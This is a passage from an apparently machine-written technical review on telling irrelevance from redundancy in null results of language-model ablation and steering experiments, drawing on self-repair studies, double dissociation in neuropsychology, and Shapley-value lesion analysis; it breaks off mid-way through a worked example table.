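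But a negative slope does not by itself mean that a unit opposes the answer in the intact model. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral-7B has a slope of −0.093 and an "own" value of +0.095. Normally the two nearly cancel, leaving a contribution of about +0.002, but at a dose of 0 the neuron contributes +0.095. Ablating it alone would therefore give a null result, while ablating it after the core would not, which is how a backup behaves. Ahmad and colleagues' law explains how such a backup can work without a switch, but the null result is just as misleading as it would be with one. This fits Gong and colleagues' argument that a component's importance depends on which other components are still available.

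Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each source contributes to repair on the same kind of name-copying sentence. When they ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model repaired 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression by known copy-suppression heads accounted for 0.32 of this, or about a third, which is close to McDougall and colleagues' 39%. Other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and normalization about 0.14. The true share from weaker suppression could be higher, because the 0.51 includes any weakening of suppressors that nobody has identified.

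They also froze the responding heads at their normal outputs to see how much worse the damage became. The table gives the results in logits for six sizes of Pythia. A negative loss means the right name's lead grew.

| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Loss with normal responses | Loss with backup heads frozen | Loss with backup and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
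| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing heads that directly contributed about 0.8 logits did no harm. In the smallest, suppression accounted for most of the repair, since freezing the suppression heads as well raised the loss from 0.08 to 0.73. The largest models repaired much less, and backup heads did a larger share of the repair. If this trend holds for other tasks, self-repair should hide fewer effects in large models than the early work on GPT-2 small suggests. But all of these results come from one kind of sentence, and the largest model had only 12 billion parameters.

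These results support Ahmad and colleagues' claim that many responses exist before any ablation, but they do not reduce self-repair to one mechanism. Normalization contributes to self-repair when researchers delete components. A slope measures how strongly a unit responds but does not explain why, and copy suppression is a different computation from the cancellation of two inputs in a neuron.

The dose law may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. On the true-or-false task, resample ablation could leave the signal unchanged on one trial and reverse it on the next. But ordinary text has no partner statement to define the dose, so nobody has shown that the same effect accounts for the noise there.

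Ahmad and colleagues' evidence is also limited because most of it comes from one task with a one-word answer. They chose units that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other units. They acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out components that become active only after an ablation.

If a later neuron always cancels part of a head's output, it should weaken the effect of steering as well as ablation. In the erasure example, adding 1 to the head's output would raise the logit by only 0.3, because the later neuron would subtract 0.7. A backup component that responds only to a loss would not offset an addition this way. Doses above +1 would test this prediction, but Ahmad and colleagues tried none.

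### Resistance to steering during generation

A model can also recover from steering in the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain topics such as how to calculate a probability, while steering every token toward an unrelated feature. They set the steering strength so that the average first attempt would score 30 out of 100, compared with about 90 without steering. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B started describing standing, sitting and lying positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

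Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. For four smaller Llama and Gemma models, the last attempt was better in less than 1% of steered responses. Without steering, no model started again in any of 7,892 responses.

McKenzie and colleagues then found 26 autoencoder features that distinguish answers that match their question from answers that do not. Setting all 26 to zero cut the share of responses with a second attempt by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while ablating random features with similar activity did not reduce the rate of successful recovery. The 26 features therefore contribute to second attempts, but most second attempts still happened without them.

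Reading its own off-topic text is evidently enough to make the model start again, so it does not need to detect the steering itself. When the researchers turned steering off and gave the model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in matched cases with steering. About 95% of the corrections without steering succeeded, compared with about half of those with steering.

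It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterward, while the steering continues. Steered continuations scored 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage the same length as the model's correction, and 54.5 for the model's own corrected text. On-topic context explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from an internal response to the steering.

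Restarts like these are too rare to explain many null results. Even if steering would otherwise have changed every response, and all of the 3.8% recovered completely, it would still have changed 96.2%. The rate could be higher in other settings. Telling Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised successful recoveries to 14.8%, and models trained to reason at length often correct themselves without being told to. McKenzie and colleagues also counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed responses that drifted back to the subject without comment. They tried a broader measure, but it gave gradual recoveries much higher scores than human judges did.

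Restarts are an especially unlikely explanation for Walsh and Barkett's null result. Their model, Gemma 3 4B, is close in size to the models that almost never recovered, and its answers consisted of a bet and a risk rating, which left little room to make an error and then correct it.

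## Double dissociation and what it adds to a null result

Walsh and Barkett's null result would be easier to interpret if they had also steered along a direction that changed Gemma's bets, because that would have shown that steering can change them. Neuroscientists get this kind of check from a double dissociation, which combines two interventions with two tasks.

In a single dissociation, an intervention impairs task X but not task Y. A double dissociation adds another intervention that impairs Y but not X. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955, while asking whether the temporal lobes are specialized for vision. Damage to both lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. According to *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), Teuber was not satisfied with showing that the same damage spares touch, because vision might simply be more vulnerable than touch to damage there. Better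 evidence would be a lesion elsewhere that impaired touch and spared vision.

Two patients with memory problems form a classic double dissociation. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, HM could still repeat six digits forward and five backward, but he could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF, who had damage to the left parietal lobe, could recall only the first of two digits, yet his long-term learning was normal. In the 1960s, most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. HM fitted that model, because long-term memory could also depend on something that short-term memory did not need. KF's normal learning did not fit it. When Elizabeth Warrington first described KF to the psychologist Tim Shallice, he told her that such a case was "theoretically impossible".

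### When one task is harder

HM's case alone could not have shown that the two kinds of memory are separate, because a single dissociation may mean only that one task is more demanding than the other. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run, even though walking also depends on the knee.

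Karl Lashley found the same thing in rats in the 1920s and 1930s. Destroying more than about 15% of the cortex, in any location, seriously disrupted a rat's ability to run a complex maze, but rats could still run a simpler maze after losing up to 50%. Removing 30% would therefore impair performance on the complex maze but not the simpler one, even though no part of the cortex was specialized for either.

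Shallice calls such a result a resource artifact. If an ablation lowers a model's accuracy on long sums but not on short ones, that could easily be another example.

### Four results in one table

Suppose that removing component A from a model lowers its accuracy on task X by 40 percentage points and does not change its accuracy on task Y. Removing component B lowers accuracy on Y by 35 points and does not change it on X.

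| | Change on task X | Change on task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | −40 points | 0 |
| Remove B | 0 | −35 points |

On its own, the null effect of A on Y could come from a bug, an inactive component or an insensitive test. The 40-point loss on X from removing A shows that the removal changed the model, and the 35-point loss on Y from removing B shows that the test of Y can detect damage. The same two losses support the null effect of B on X. Differences in difficulty cannot explain the table either, because if X were the more fragile task, removing B should have harmed it too.

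This support has limits. Suppose the model normally gets 85% of the questions on Y right, and each condition uses a different set of 200 questions. The 95% confidence interval for a measured change of zero runs from about −7 to +7 points, so removing A could still lower accuracy on Y by 5 points. The loss on X shows only that the ablation affected something X depends on. If Y reads the same information from another token position, the ablation may have left that copy in place.

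The table also doesn't rule out that A can help with Y. Removing B lowers accuracy on Y from 85% to 50%, so B has no perfect backup. But 50% is still well above chance if each question has four possible answers, and A might be producing some of that remaining performance as a partial backup. If so, removing both might lower accuracy to 25%, whereas accuracy would stay at 50% if A is irrelevant. The table is the same in both cases, so only removing A and B together could distinguish them.

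Walsh and Barkett's experiment covers only one of the two interventions needed for a double dissociation. Steering along their direction barely changed the scenario labels and did not change the typical bet. Steering along a direction for the amount of money at stake might provide the other half, if it changed the bets and left the labels alone. Katz and colleagues' work on monkeys covers three of the four combinations of intervention and behavior. Silencing MT impaired motion judgments, while silencing LIP had no significant effect on them but did shift free choices between two targets. The fourth combination is the effect of silencing MT on those free choices.

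### From two deficits to two systems

Psychologists have mostly used double dissociations to support a stronger claim, that the mind has separate systems for the two tasks. Davies lists the assumptions this inference requires. The mind must consist of partly independent components, and healthy people must all have the same components. Damage must not create new components, and the rest of the system must keep working as before, as far as the damage allows.

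Some of these assumptions are safer in a language model. An ablation leaves the other weights unchanged, so it cannot create new components, and researchers can make both interventions on identical copies of one model. But they still have to assume that the model consists of partly independent components.

Shallice showed that even two opposite deficits can come from one system. Imagine two patients with different amounts of damage to it:

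| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild damage | 95% correct | 70% correct |
| Severe damage | 10% correct | 20% correct |

One patient does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the other does better on task 2 than on task 1, but the patient with milder damage outperforms the other on both. Shallice therefore looked for a crossover, in which each patient outperforms the other on one task. If more damage never improves performance, different amounts of damage to a single system cannot produce a crossover.

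The table for A and B has a crossover, because the model does better on X without B than without A, and better on Y without A than without B. Each comparison stays within one task, so it doesn't matter whether a point on X is worth the same as a point on Y. Comparing losses across tasks is riskier. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes ablating one attention head or sublayer at a time to see whether a model's comprehension and production suffer differently. The study withdrew its index for each site because the result depended on how the two scores were scaled.

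In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) pointed out that a single process can mimic a double dissociation. This can easily happen by accident in steering experiments. For example, a model might refuse every harmful request and answer every harmless one, with a single direction controlling how readily it refuses. Adding the direction makes it refuse harmless requests, while it still refuses all the harmful ones. Subtracting the direction makes it answer harmful requests, while it still answers all the harmless ones. One direction has therefore produced a double dissociation with a crossover. Both null results are ceiling effects, since both scores started at 100%.

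Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test called a reversed association. The scores on both tasks must change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, explain that a single process cannot produce this pattern if strengthening it always moves a given score in the same direction. In the refusal example, the two scores never fall together, but if A and B are separate, removing both should lower both scores. Comparing that result with the intact model would complete the reversed association.

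Dunn and Kirsner also thought that a reversed association required two processes that could vary independently. Kadlec and van Rooij found a counterexample. Suppose that the score on task 1 is p + q and the score on task 2 is q, on some arbitrary scale, and that q always equals −p²:

| p | q | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

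Raising p from 0 to 0.5 moves the two scores in opposite directions, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers both. This pattern is a reversed association. There are two processes, but q cannot change unless p does.

### Opposite deficits without a module for each task

Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) makes the best-known objection to inferring separate systems from a double dissociation. It uses a small neural network that turned written words into patterns of semantic features. Feedforward connections produced a rough version of a word's meaning, and recurrent connections refined it by feeding the pattern back through a set of "clean-up" units.

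Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones, and those features tended to occur together, so during training the recurrent connections became better at completing the meanings of concrete words. When Plaut removed 20% of the feedforward connections, the rough versions got worse, but the recurrent clean-up corrected many of the concrete words, so abstract words were impaired more. When he removed 70% of the recurrent connections, concrete words were impaired more because the network had relied on those connections to complete their meanings.

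Both sets of connections processed both kinds of word, so neither was a module for only concrete or only abstract words. The double dissociation correctly showed that the two sets did different jobs, but it could not show what those jobs were. Similarly, the table for A and B is good evidence that the two components contribute differently, but weak evidence that A is "the component for X".

Random damage within one pathway is a more serious problem. According to Malharin and colleagues, damaging either of Plaut's pathways could produce either deficit, depending on which connections were lost. They repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had only letter units and meaning units. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each version, and randomly removed 10% to 80% of one set of connections.

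Removing letter-to-meaning connections usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage, a few of the 100 copies had more trouble with concrete words. Removing recurrent connections almost always harmed concrete words more. The evidence from the letter-to-meaning connections is weaker than it seems, because Malharin and colleagues counted a copy as showing a dissociation if it did worse on one kind of word, even if it was also bad at the other. When 100 copies vary around an average, a few will probably show the opposite pattern. Few of these would count toward a double dissociation if one task had to be unimpaired.

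### Searching through many lesions

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue that apparent double dissociations can be the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage one system in enough random ways, a few lesions will happen to harm one task much more than the other, and a few will do the reverse.

Davies describes a later test of this idea by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow. They trained a single network to produce plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of the connections. They counted a task as intact if performance was at least 95% of normal and as impaired if it was at most 50%. Regular verbs were intact and irregular verbs impaired in 126 copies, and the opposite was true in one copy.

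For two copies chosen at random, the chance of getting one of each is

2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

A researcher who made only two lesions and found a double dissociation could therefore almost rule out this kind of accident, but one who searched all 13,720 copies would find 126 pairs that show one. The imbalance is also informative, because Plunkett and Bandelow would expect a network with two separate routes to produce the two deficits more evenly.

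Interpretability researchers often search through many ablations, so they should report how many they tried and test the selected ones on new tasks. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes sets of attention heads whose removal made a model's text resemble that of people with a particular type of aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by brain damage. The study used a task about Cinderella to find one set and a task about a sandwich to find another. In one comparison of 18 such sets, only one produced the intended type of aphasia on both tasks.

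### A best explanation rather than a proof

Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was "what is needed for conclusive proof" of specialization. Shallice later complained that colleagues had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate systems "illicitly as almost having the force of a logical inference". He gave the counterexample of two patients with blind spots in different places. One can see at 9 degrees from the center of gaze but not at 15, and the other has the reverse pattern. They form a double dissociation, although the cells responsible for vision at the two positions do not belong to separate systems.

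Davies argues that such counterexamples refute a rule that good researchers never needed. Like the neuropsychologist Max Coltheart, he treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, and separate systems are only one candidate. Networks like Plaut's matter because they add other candidates that researchers have to compare. Bayes' theorem shows how the evidence counts:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result with two systems ÷ chance with one)

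For example, suppose other evidence makes one system 10 times as likely as two. If the double dissociation is 20 times as likely with two systems as with one, the odds become 2 to 1 in favor of two. If it is only 5 times as likely, the odds become 2 to 1 in favor of one, even though the result is still evidence for two. After a search through thousands of lesions, a double dissociation may be nearly as likely with one system as with two, and then it hardly changes the odds.

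The psychologist Nick Chater goes further and concludes that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to reveal the structure of the mind. Each pattern of deficits has to be judged individually, and a single dissociation can sometimes be informative by itself. For example, patients who can read familiar words but not made-up ones already pose a problem for some network models of reading.

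Most of these objections do not apply when a double dissociation is used only to check two null results. For that purpose, it does not matter whether A and B are modules or whether the researcher chose them from thousands of candidates. Ceiling effects like those in the refusal example are still a problem.

### Double dissociations in language models

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of a model that matter more to one language than to others. They fine-tuned six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on novels in English, Chinese and French, and used the gradients to estimate how important each parameter was to each language. They then set to zero either the 1% of parameters most important across all three languages or the 1% most specific to one language.

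To measure the damage, they used each model's activations to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing the shared parameters reduced the correlation between the predicted and actual scans by 60.32%. They compared this with removing random parameters, but concede that the comparison does not fully rule out general damage. In one model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, so the lesion essentially destroyed its ability to use language.

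The language-specific lesions were more selective, each weakening the predictions most for native speakers of the matching language. The English and French lesions also affected each other's speakers more than they affected Chinese speakers, while the Chinese lesion had weaker effects on the other two groups.

English and Chinese therefore come closest to a double dissociation, but the difference is one of degree and does not show that either lesion left the other language intact. The outcome measure, like a probe, also shows only what can be decoded from the damaged model's activations. Testing how well each damaged model predicts text in each language would be more direct.

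In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested behavior directly by giving six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. Each problem had two versions with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each task, they picked the 0.1% of neurons that seemed to contribute most to the correct answer. They then ran the model on problems from a different task, replacing those neurons' activations with their values from the other version of each problem.

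| Neurons replaced | Accuracy loss on other tasks of the same type | Average accuracy loss on other types |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The team replaced the same fraction of neurons each time, and the damage depended on which ones they replaced, so the design has a built-in control. They also tested on tasks that had not been used to choose the neurons, which makes selection much less of a concern. Language and physical reasoning form the clearest pair. When the team replaced the language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly. Replacing the physical-reasoning neurons led the models to wrong conclusions, which they expressed in well-formed sentences. This is close to a true double dissociation, although the 4.1% loss is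 an average over three types of task and does not by itself show that language was unimpaired.

However, the labels may be too broad. Five of the eight language tasks depended on singular and plural forms, and seven of the nine physical tasks used the same prompt template, so some of the neurons may be specialized for grammatical number or for a kind of prompt. Han and colleagues found that similar wording did not fully explain the overlap between tasks. They also point out that GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three types of reasoning.

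The null effect of the language neurons on reasoning is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues suggest that language neurons in the early layers parse a problem before other neurons reason about it. If the reasoning depended on the neurons they replaced, accuracy should have fallen by much more than 0.5%. The drop may be small partly because the two versions of a problem are worded so similarly that swapping activations between them leaves most of the parsing intact. But they got similar results when they set the neurons to zero or to their averages, which would have removed that shared information. Either the neurons they replaced do not parse the reasoning problems, or other neurons can do it without them.

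## Tests that separate irrelevance from redundancy

Further tests can often show whether a null result like Han and colleagues' reflects irrelevance or redundancy. The table lists five in a sensible order, since removing several carriers at once is of little use if the removal method doesn't work.

| Test | Reading that it can exclude |
|---|---|
| Measure the feature after the intervention | The intervention left the feature as it was |
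| Run a positive control at the same place | No change at that place could have affected the measure |
| Vary the dose in both directions | The dose was too small or had the wrong sign |
| Remove all known carriers together | The known carriers cover for each other |
| Hold later components at their normal outputs | Later components made up for the loss |

If the controls work and the behavior still doesn't change, irrelevance is the best remaining explanation, unless the model has carriers that nobody has found.

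### Checking the intervention

Researchers know how large a push they applied, but not always how far it moved the feature. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied two autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, one that tends to activate on familiar names and one that tends to activate on unfamiliar names. When they pushed along the direction for unfamiliar names, the feature's value, as measured by the autoencoder, moved only about 29% as far as they intended, so they made each push 3.5 times as large. They also set a tolerance in advance and discarded any result that left the feature's value outside it.

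The positive control used the fact that Gemma answers questions about "Battlefield Play4Free" more accurately than questions about "BFP4F", the same game. Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Copying the whole residual-stream vector at the name's last token from the common-name prompt into the other prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the value of the known-name feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 1.6. The full copy shows that a change at that token can produce nearly all of the effect and that the measure can detect it, so neither the token nor the measure explains the null result for the known-name feature.

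Steering with a different feature at the same place is a weaker control, but it is often easier to arrange. *Knocked Off Course* (2026), a study of models that control robots, tests whether a robot's turn depends on a direction that represents unwanted rotation. As a positive control, it steers at the same token along the direction that represents the target's location. This shows whether any change at that token can alter the turn.

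### Varying the dose and swapping values

Che and Li's dose experiment shows why testing a single dose can mislead. They set the unknown-name feature to a value near the top of its natural range, and the share of questions that Gemma declined to answer or said it couldn't answer rose by 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it beyond that range raised the share by 12 points. The original work on this feature used about the same value but applied it to every token from the name to the end of the prompt, which raised the share from 33% to 79%.

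A researcher who tried only natural values would have reported a null result, even though extreme values had a strong effect. The two results are compatible because a large push can work through pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Natural values can also have large effects in this kind of experiment. When Che and Li set a refusal direction to its average value on refused requests, refusals rose by 29 points.

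Ahmad and colleagues found that responses leveled off once the dose went past a full reversal of the signal, so a few extreme doses would reveal little about the effects of ordinary ones. It is therefore best to use several doses within the natural range, on both sides of the feature's usual value.

Copying a direction's natural values back and forth between two prompts can also help separate irrelevance from redundancy. Che and Li found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates known from unknown names. Llama declined to answer about 45 percentage points more often when the name was unknown. Copying the direction's value from a prompt with an unknown name into one with a known name reproduced 89% of that difference, but the reverse copy removed only 7% of it. This is how an input to an OR gate behaves. A similar direction in Gemma behaved more like an input to an AND gate, since adding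 it reproduced only 27% of the difference and removing it eliminated 61%.

### Joint removal and freezing

If adding a feature changes the behavior but removing it doesn't, the next step is to remove every known carrier. Removal at a single place can miss much of the effect. When Che and Li set their refusal direction to zero at one layer and one token, refusals fell by 5 points. When they projected it out at every layer and token, refusals fell by 45 points on the same 100 prompts.

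*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports projecting a direction out of all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can write it back if researchers remove it from only one. In two sets of 50 prompts, the behavior still appeared in 9 answers in one set and 5 in the other. The direction therefore carried most, but not all, of the behavior.

If removing components together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, that is good evidence of redundancy, provided the measure has no ceiling. If removing them together also has no effect, freezing later components at their normal outputs can show whether those components are still compensating for the removal. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, the correct name's lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Freezing the eight documented backup heads as well lowered the lead by another 0.57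 logits.

It is better to freeze only the later components whose support for the behavior grew after the ablation. Freezing every later component would leave only the direct effect, so a feature that works through later layers would appear to do nothing. Selective freezing also helps distinguish two kinds of redundancy. It blocks a backup that takes over after the ablation, but it has no effect on a component that was already supporting the behavior, because a frozen component keeps adding its normal output, which may itself carry the feature.

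### Searching for unknown carriers

Twenty candidate components form 190 pairs and over a million subsets, which is too many to test in a large model. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. The researcher removes each candidate alone, keeps the removal that does the most damage, then tests each of the other 19 together with it, and repeats the process with those that remain. Choosing five components this way takes 20 + 19 + 18 + 17 + 16 = 90 runs.

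Greedy search can miss redundant components. If two components are perfect backups for each other, removing either one alone does nothing, so the search may not select either one. Researchers can solve this problem by removing all 20 components and restoring them one at a time, because either backup alone will bring the behavior back. However, this would miss two components that work only in combination.

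Another greedy method removes the least important component at each step. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes researchers who pruned attention heads this way, measuring the remaining heads again after each removal in case some had compensated. The resulting model needed only 21% of its attention parameters. This method is good for finding a small set of heads that is enough for a task, but it doesn't reliably identify which heads were irrelevant. If two heads were perfect backups for each other, one would be removed as useless, and the other would then be essential.

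If researchers already know some of the components that carry a behavior, they can remove those and look for others that become more important. Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again with the known heads removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. With the three name movers removed, a documented backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for chance. Freezing the eight top-ranked heads caused a drop of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

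Outside this well-studied example, the evidence is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with a direct measure of how much each head repaired, on four kinds of head in GPT-2 small. The two agreed in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Failing to find a backup circuit does not prove that none exists. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the circuits that four models use to represent whether something is alive, then running the same search again. The second search found no strong, compact replacement in any of the models. The study notes that a backup could still exist if it were spread over many more connections or worked only on other kinds of text.

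The unknown carriers may also be other directions in the same layer. To find them, researchers can train a probe, project out its direction, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than chance. Suppose two groups of texts differ by 1 on average along each of two perpendicular directions, and the first probe uses only one of them. Projecting out that direction leaves a difference of 1 along the other, which the next probe can find. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a direction that combines both, and projecting that out makes the averages equal in one step.

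Even when every linear probe fails, the model may still read the information nonlinearly or from another token. Each round of removal also deletes whatever else the model stores along the removed direction, so researchers should compare the result with that of removing the same number of random directions.

### Sharing credit with Shapley values

Multi-lesion analysis combines the results of many joint removals into one number for each component. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*, based it on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine removing every component and then restoring them in a random order. A component's Shapley value is the average improvement in performance when it comes back:

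φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of components restored before i, and v is the performance with only the listed components working. For two full backups, a and b, there are two possible orders:

| Order of restoration | Gain from a | Gain from b |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1 | 0 |
| b, then a | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Each earns one half, although removing either alone does nothing. A component that never makes a difference earns zero.

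Two components that are useful only together also have Shapley values of one half each, because the full contribution is assigned to whichever is restored later. The Shapley value therefore shows that both matter but not how they combine. To measure how they combine, *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) takes what a pair contributes together and subtracts what each contributes when the other is missing. This gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for two backups and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for two components that are useful only together. The signs are reversed if the same subtraction is applied to the damage from removing the components.

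Fakhar and Hilgetag tested the method on a small network evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing one neuron, labeled 0, barely changed the network's score, but multi-lesion analysis ranked it as the most important neuron. Neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. One of its inputs excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Cutting only that self-connection did more damage than any other single cut, because the player then did nothing too often. Removing the whole neuron removed both the inhibition and the activity it restrained. A null result can therefore also come from a component whose parts have opposing effects that cancel out, which is neither irrelevance nor redundancy.

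The main practical problem is the number of combinations. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, analyzed how eight pairs of sensory neurons guide a worm toward chemicals. Eight pairs have 256 combinations, but they had results for only 31 and used a statistical model to predict the rest. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies the method to 150 brain areas, which have far too many combinations to observe. Testing combinations is easier in language models because researchers can run any of them. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orderings of the components, which for 20 components would take about 20,000 runs instead of a million.

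A component with a value near zero can still matter, because it may help in some combinations and do harm in others. Kaufman and colleagues found one pair of neurons with a negative value, meaning the worms did better on average without it. Researchers should look at the gain in each combination as well as the average.

### Random controls for large removals

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that removing one group of attention heads, which included five induction heads, destroyed 94.7% of a model's ability to copy from earlier text. Removing enough of any network will damage it, so this result needs a control that tests whether removing the same number of other heads does as much damage. The control heads should come from outside the original group, because if the two sets overlapped and both removals did great damage, the shared heads could be responsible for both.

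Good controls match the real removal in as many other ways as possible. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets most like the name movers in depth, in how much their removal hurt the task and in how much it changed the output. When they removed those sets and scanned for backups, a documented backup outranked another head only 40% of the time. So the successful scan did not just pick out heads that become important after any damage.

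Random controls can also change how researchers interpret a null result. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) describes a model of gene activity in which interfering with the heads that seemed to carry the most information about gene regulation had no effect, while removing 20 random heads did some harm. The study attributes this to redundancy across the model, but the result would fit equally well if the top-ranked heads were irrelevant. The measure was also not very sensitive, since even the significant drop was only from about 0.704 to 0.697.

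The control should also be able to change the model's output. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, projecting out a random direction changed the text of 42 of 50 answers in one set and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behavior remained, so disturbing the model to that extent is not enough to remove it.

### Steering or ablation

Danilov and colleagues prefer steering to ablation because steering adds a signal, so its effect can show even when backups, split features or copies at other tokens carry the same signal. In an early check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behavior they already knew was connected to it. They acknowledge that their steering doses push the model outside its normal range, so they rely only on the direction and consistency of an effect, not its size.

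This approach risks false positives. Danilov and colleagues ran the same test on 50 random directions per layer, and 72%, 60% and 40% of them passed at the early, middle and late layers. Most that passed had no consistent effect across different kinds of prompt, and none brought out the Assistant in a role-play or a story, as some real features did. The random directions therefore don't undermine the main findings, but they show that a visible change after strong steering is weak evidence by itself.

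Steering several features together can also have a weak effect. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* reports that steering some individual features in Gemma-2-9B worked better than steering the whole group they came from.

A 2026 forum post argues for a stricter standard, in which a direction should pass three tests before anyone uses it to monitor or control a model: it should detect the behavior, change the behavior when added or subtracted, and stop the behavior when projected out. The author regards only the third test as real proof, because a large enough push along a merely correlated direction can also change what a model does.

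The author tried this on refusal and sycophancy in several models, finding directions with both a difference between averages and a trained probe. For sycophancy in Llama-3, projecting out the difference between averages stopped the behavior, while projecting out the probe's direction had no clear effect. With only the probe, the author could easily have concluded that Llama-3 doesn't use any sycophancy feature, but the null result applied only to that direction. Neither method was always better, since for refusal in Gemma-2 projecting out the probe's direction worked, while projecting out the difference between averages slightly raised refusals. *Centered Ablation* (2026) similarly reports that the direction that best separated two groups of texts was the least effective one to ablate.

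The two positions are closer than they seem. Silencing is the right standard for claiming that a model depends on a particular direction, and steering is the better way to learn whether a feature can affect a behavior. But a direction can fail the silencing test and still be used. The forum post acknowledges that later components can rebuild what researchers remove, and Che and Li's direction in Llama would fail the test at the token they studied, even though its natural value can produce most of the behavior.

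The choice of method also affects which components look important. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads in several ways and then steered the top-ranked ones. In one test on Qwen-14B, steering toward refusal succeeded 48% of the time with heads chosen by patching, 20% with random heads and 8% with heads chosen by knocking them out. A head that a model needs is therefore not necessarily a good place to steer, although knockout did better than patching in one test of making the model write verse.

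### A null result taken through every test

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a model defines technical terms in 70% of its answers to people who say they are beginners, and in 20% of its answers to experts. A researcher finds a "beginner" direction at the last token of the prompt and sets it to its average value for experts. The model still defines terms in 69% of its answers to beginners. With 2,000 prompts per condition, an equivalence test rules out a change of 5 points or more. The researcher then runs the five tests:

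| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the feature | Its value at the last token falls from 8 to 2, the average for experts | The intervention changed the feature |
| Positive control | When asked whether the user is a beginner, the model says yes 40% of the time instead of 95% | Changing the feature there can affect an answer |
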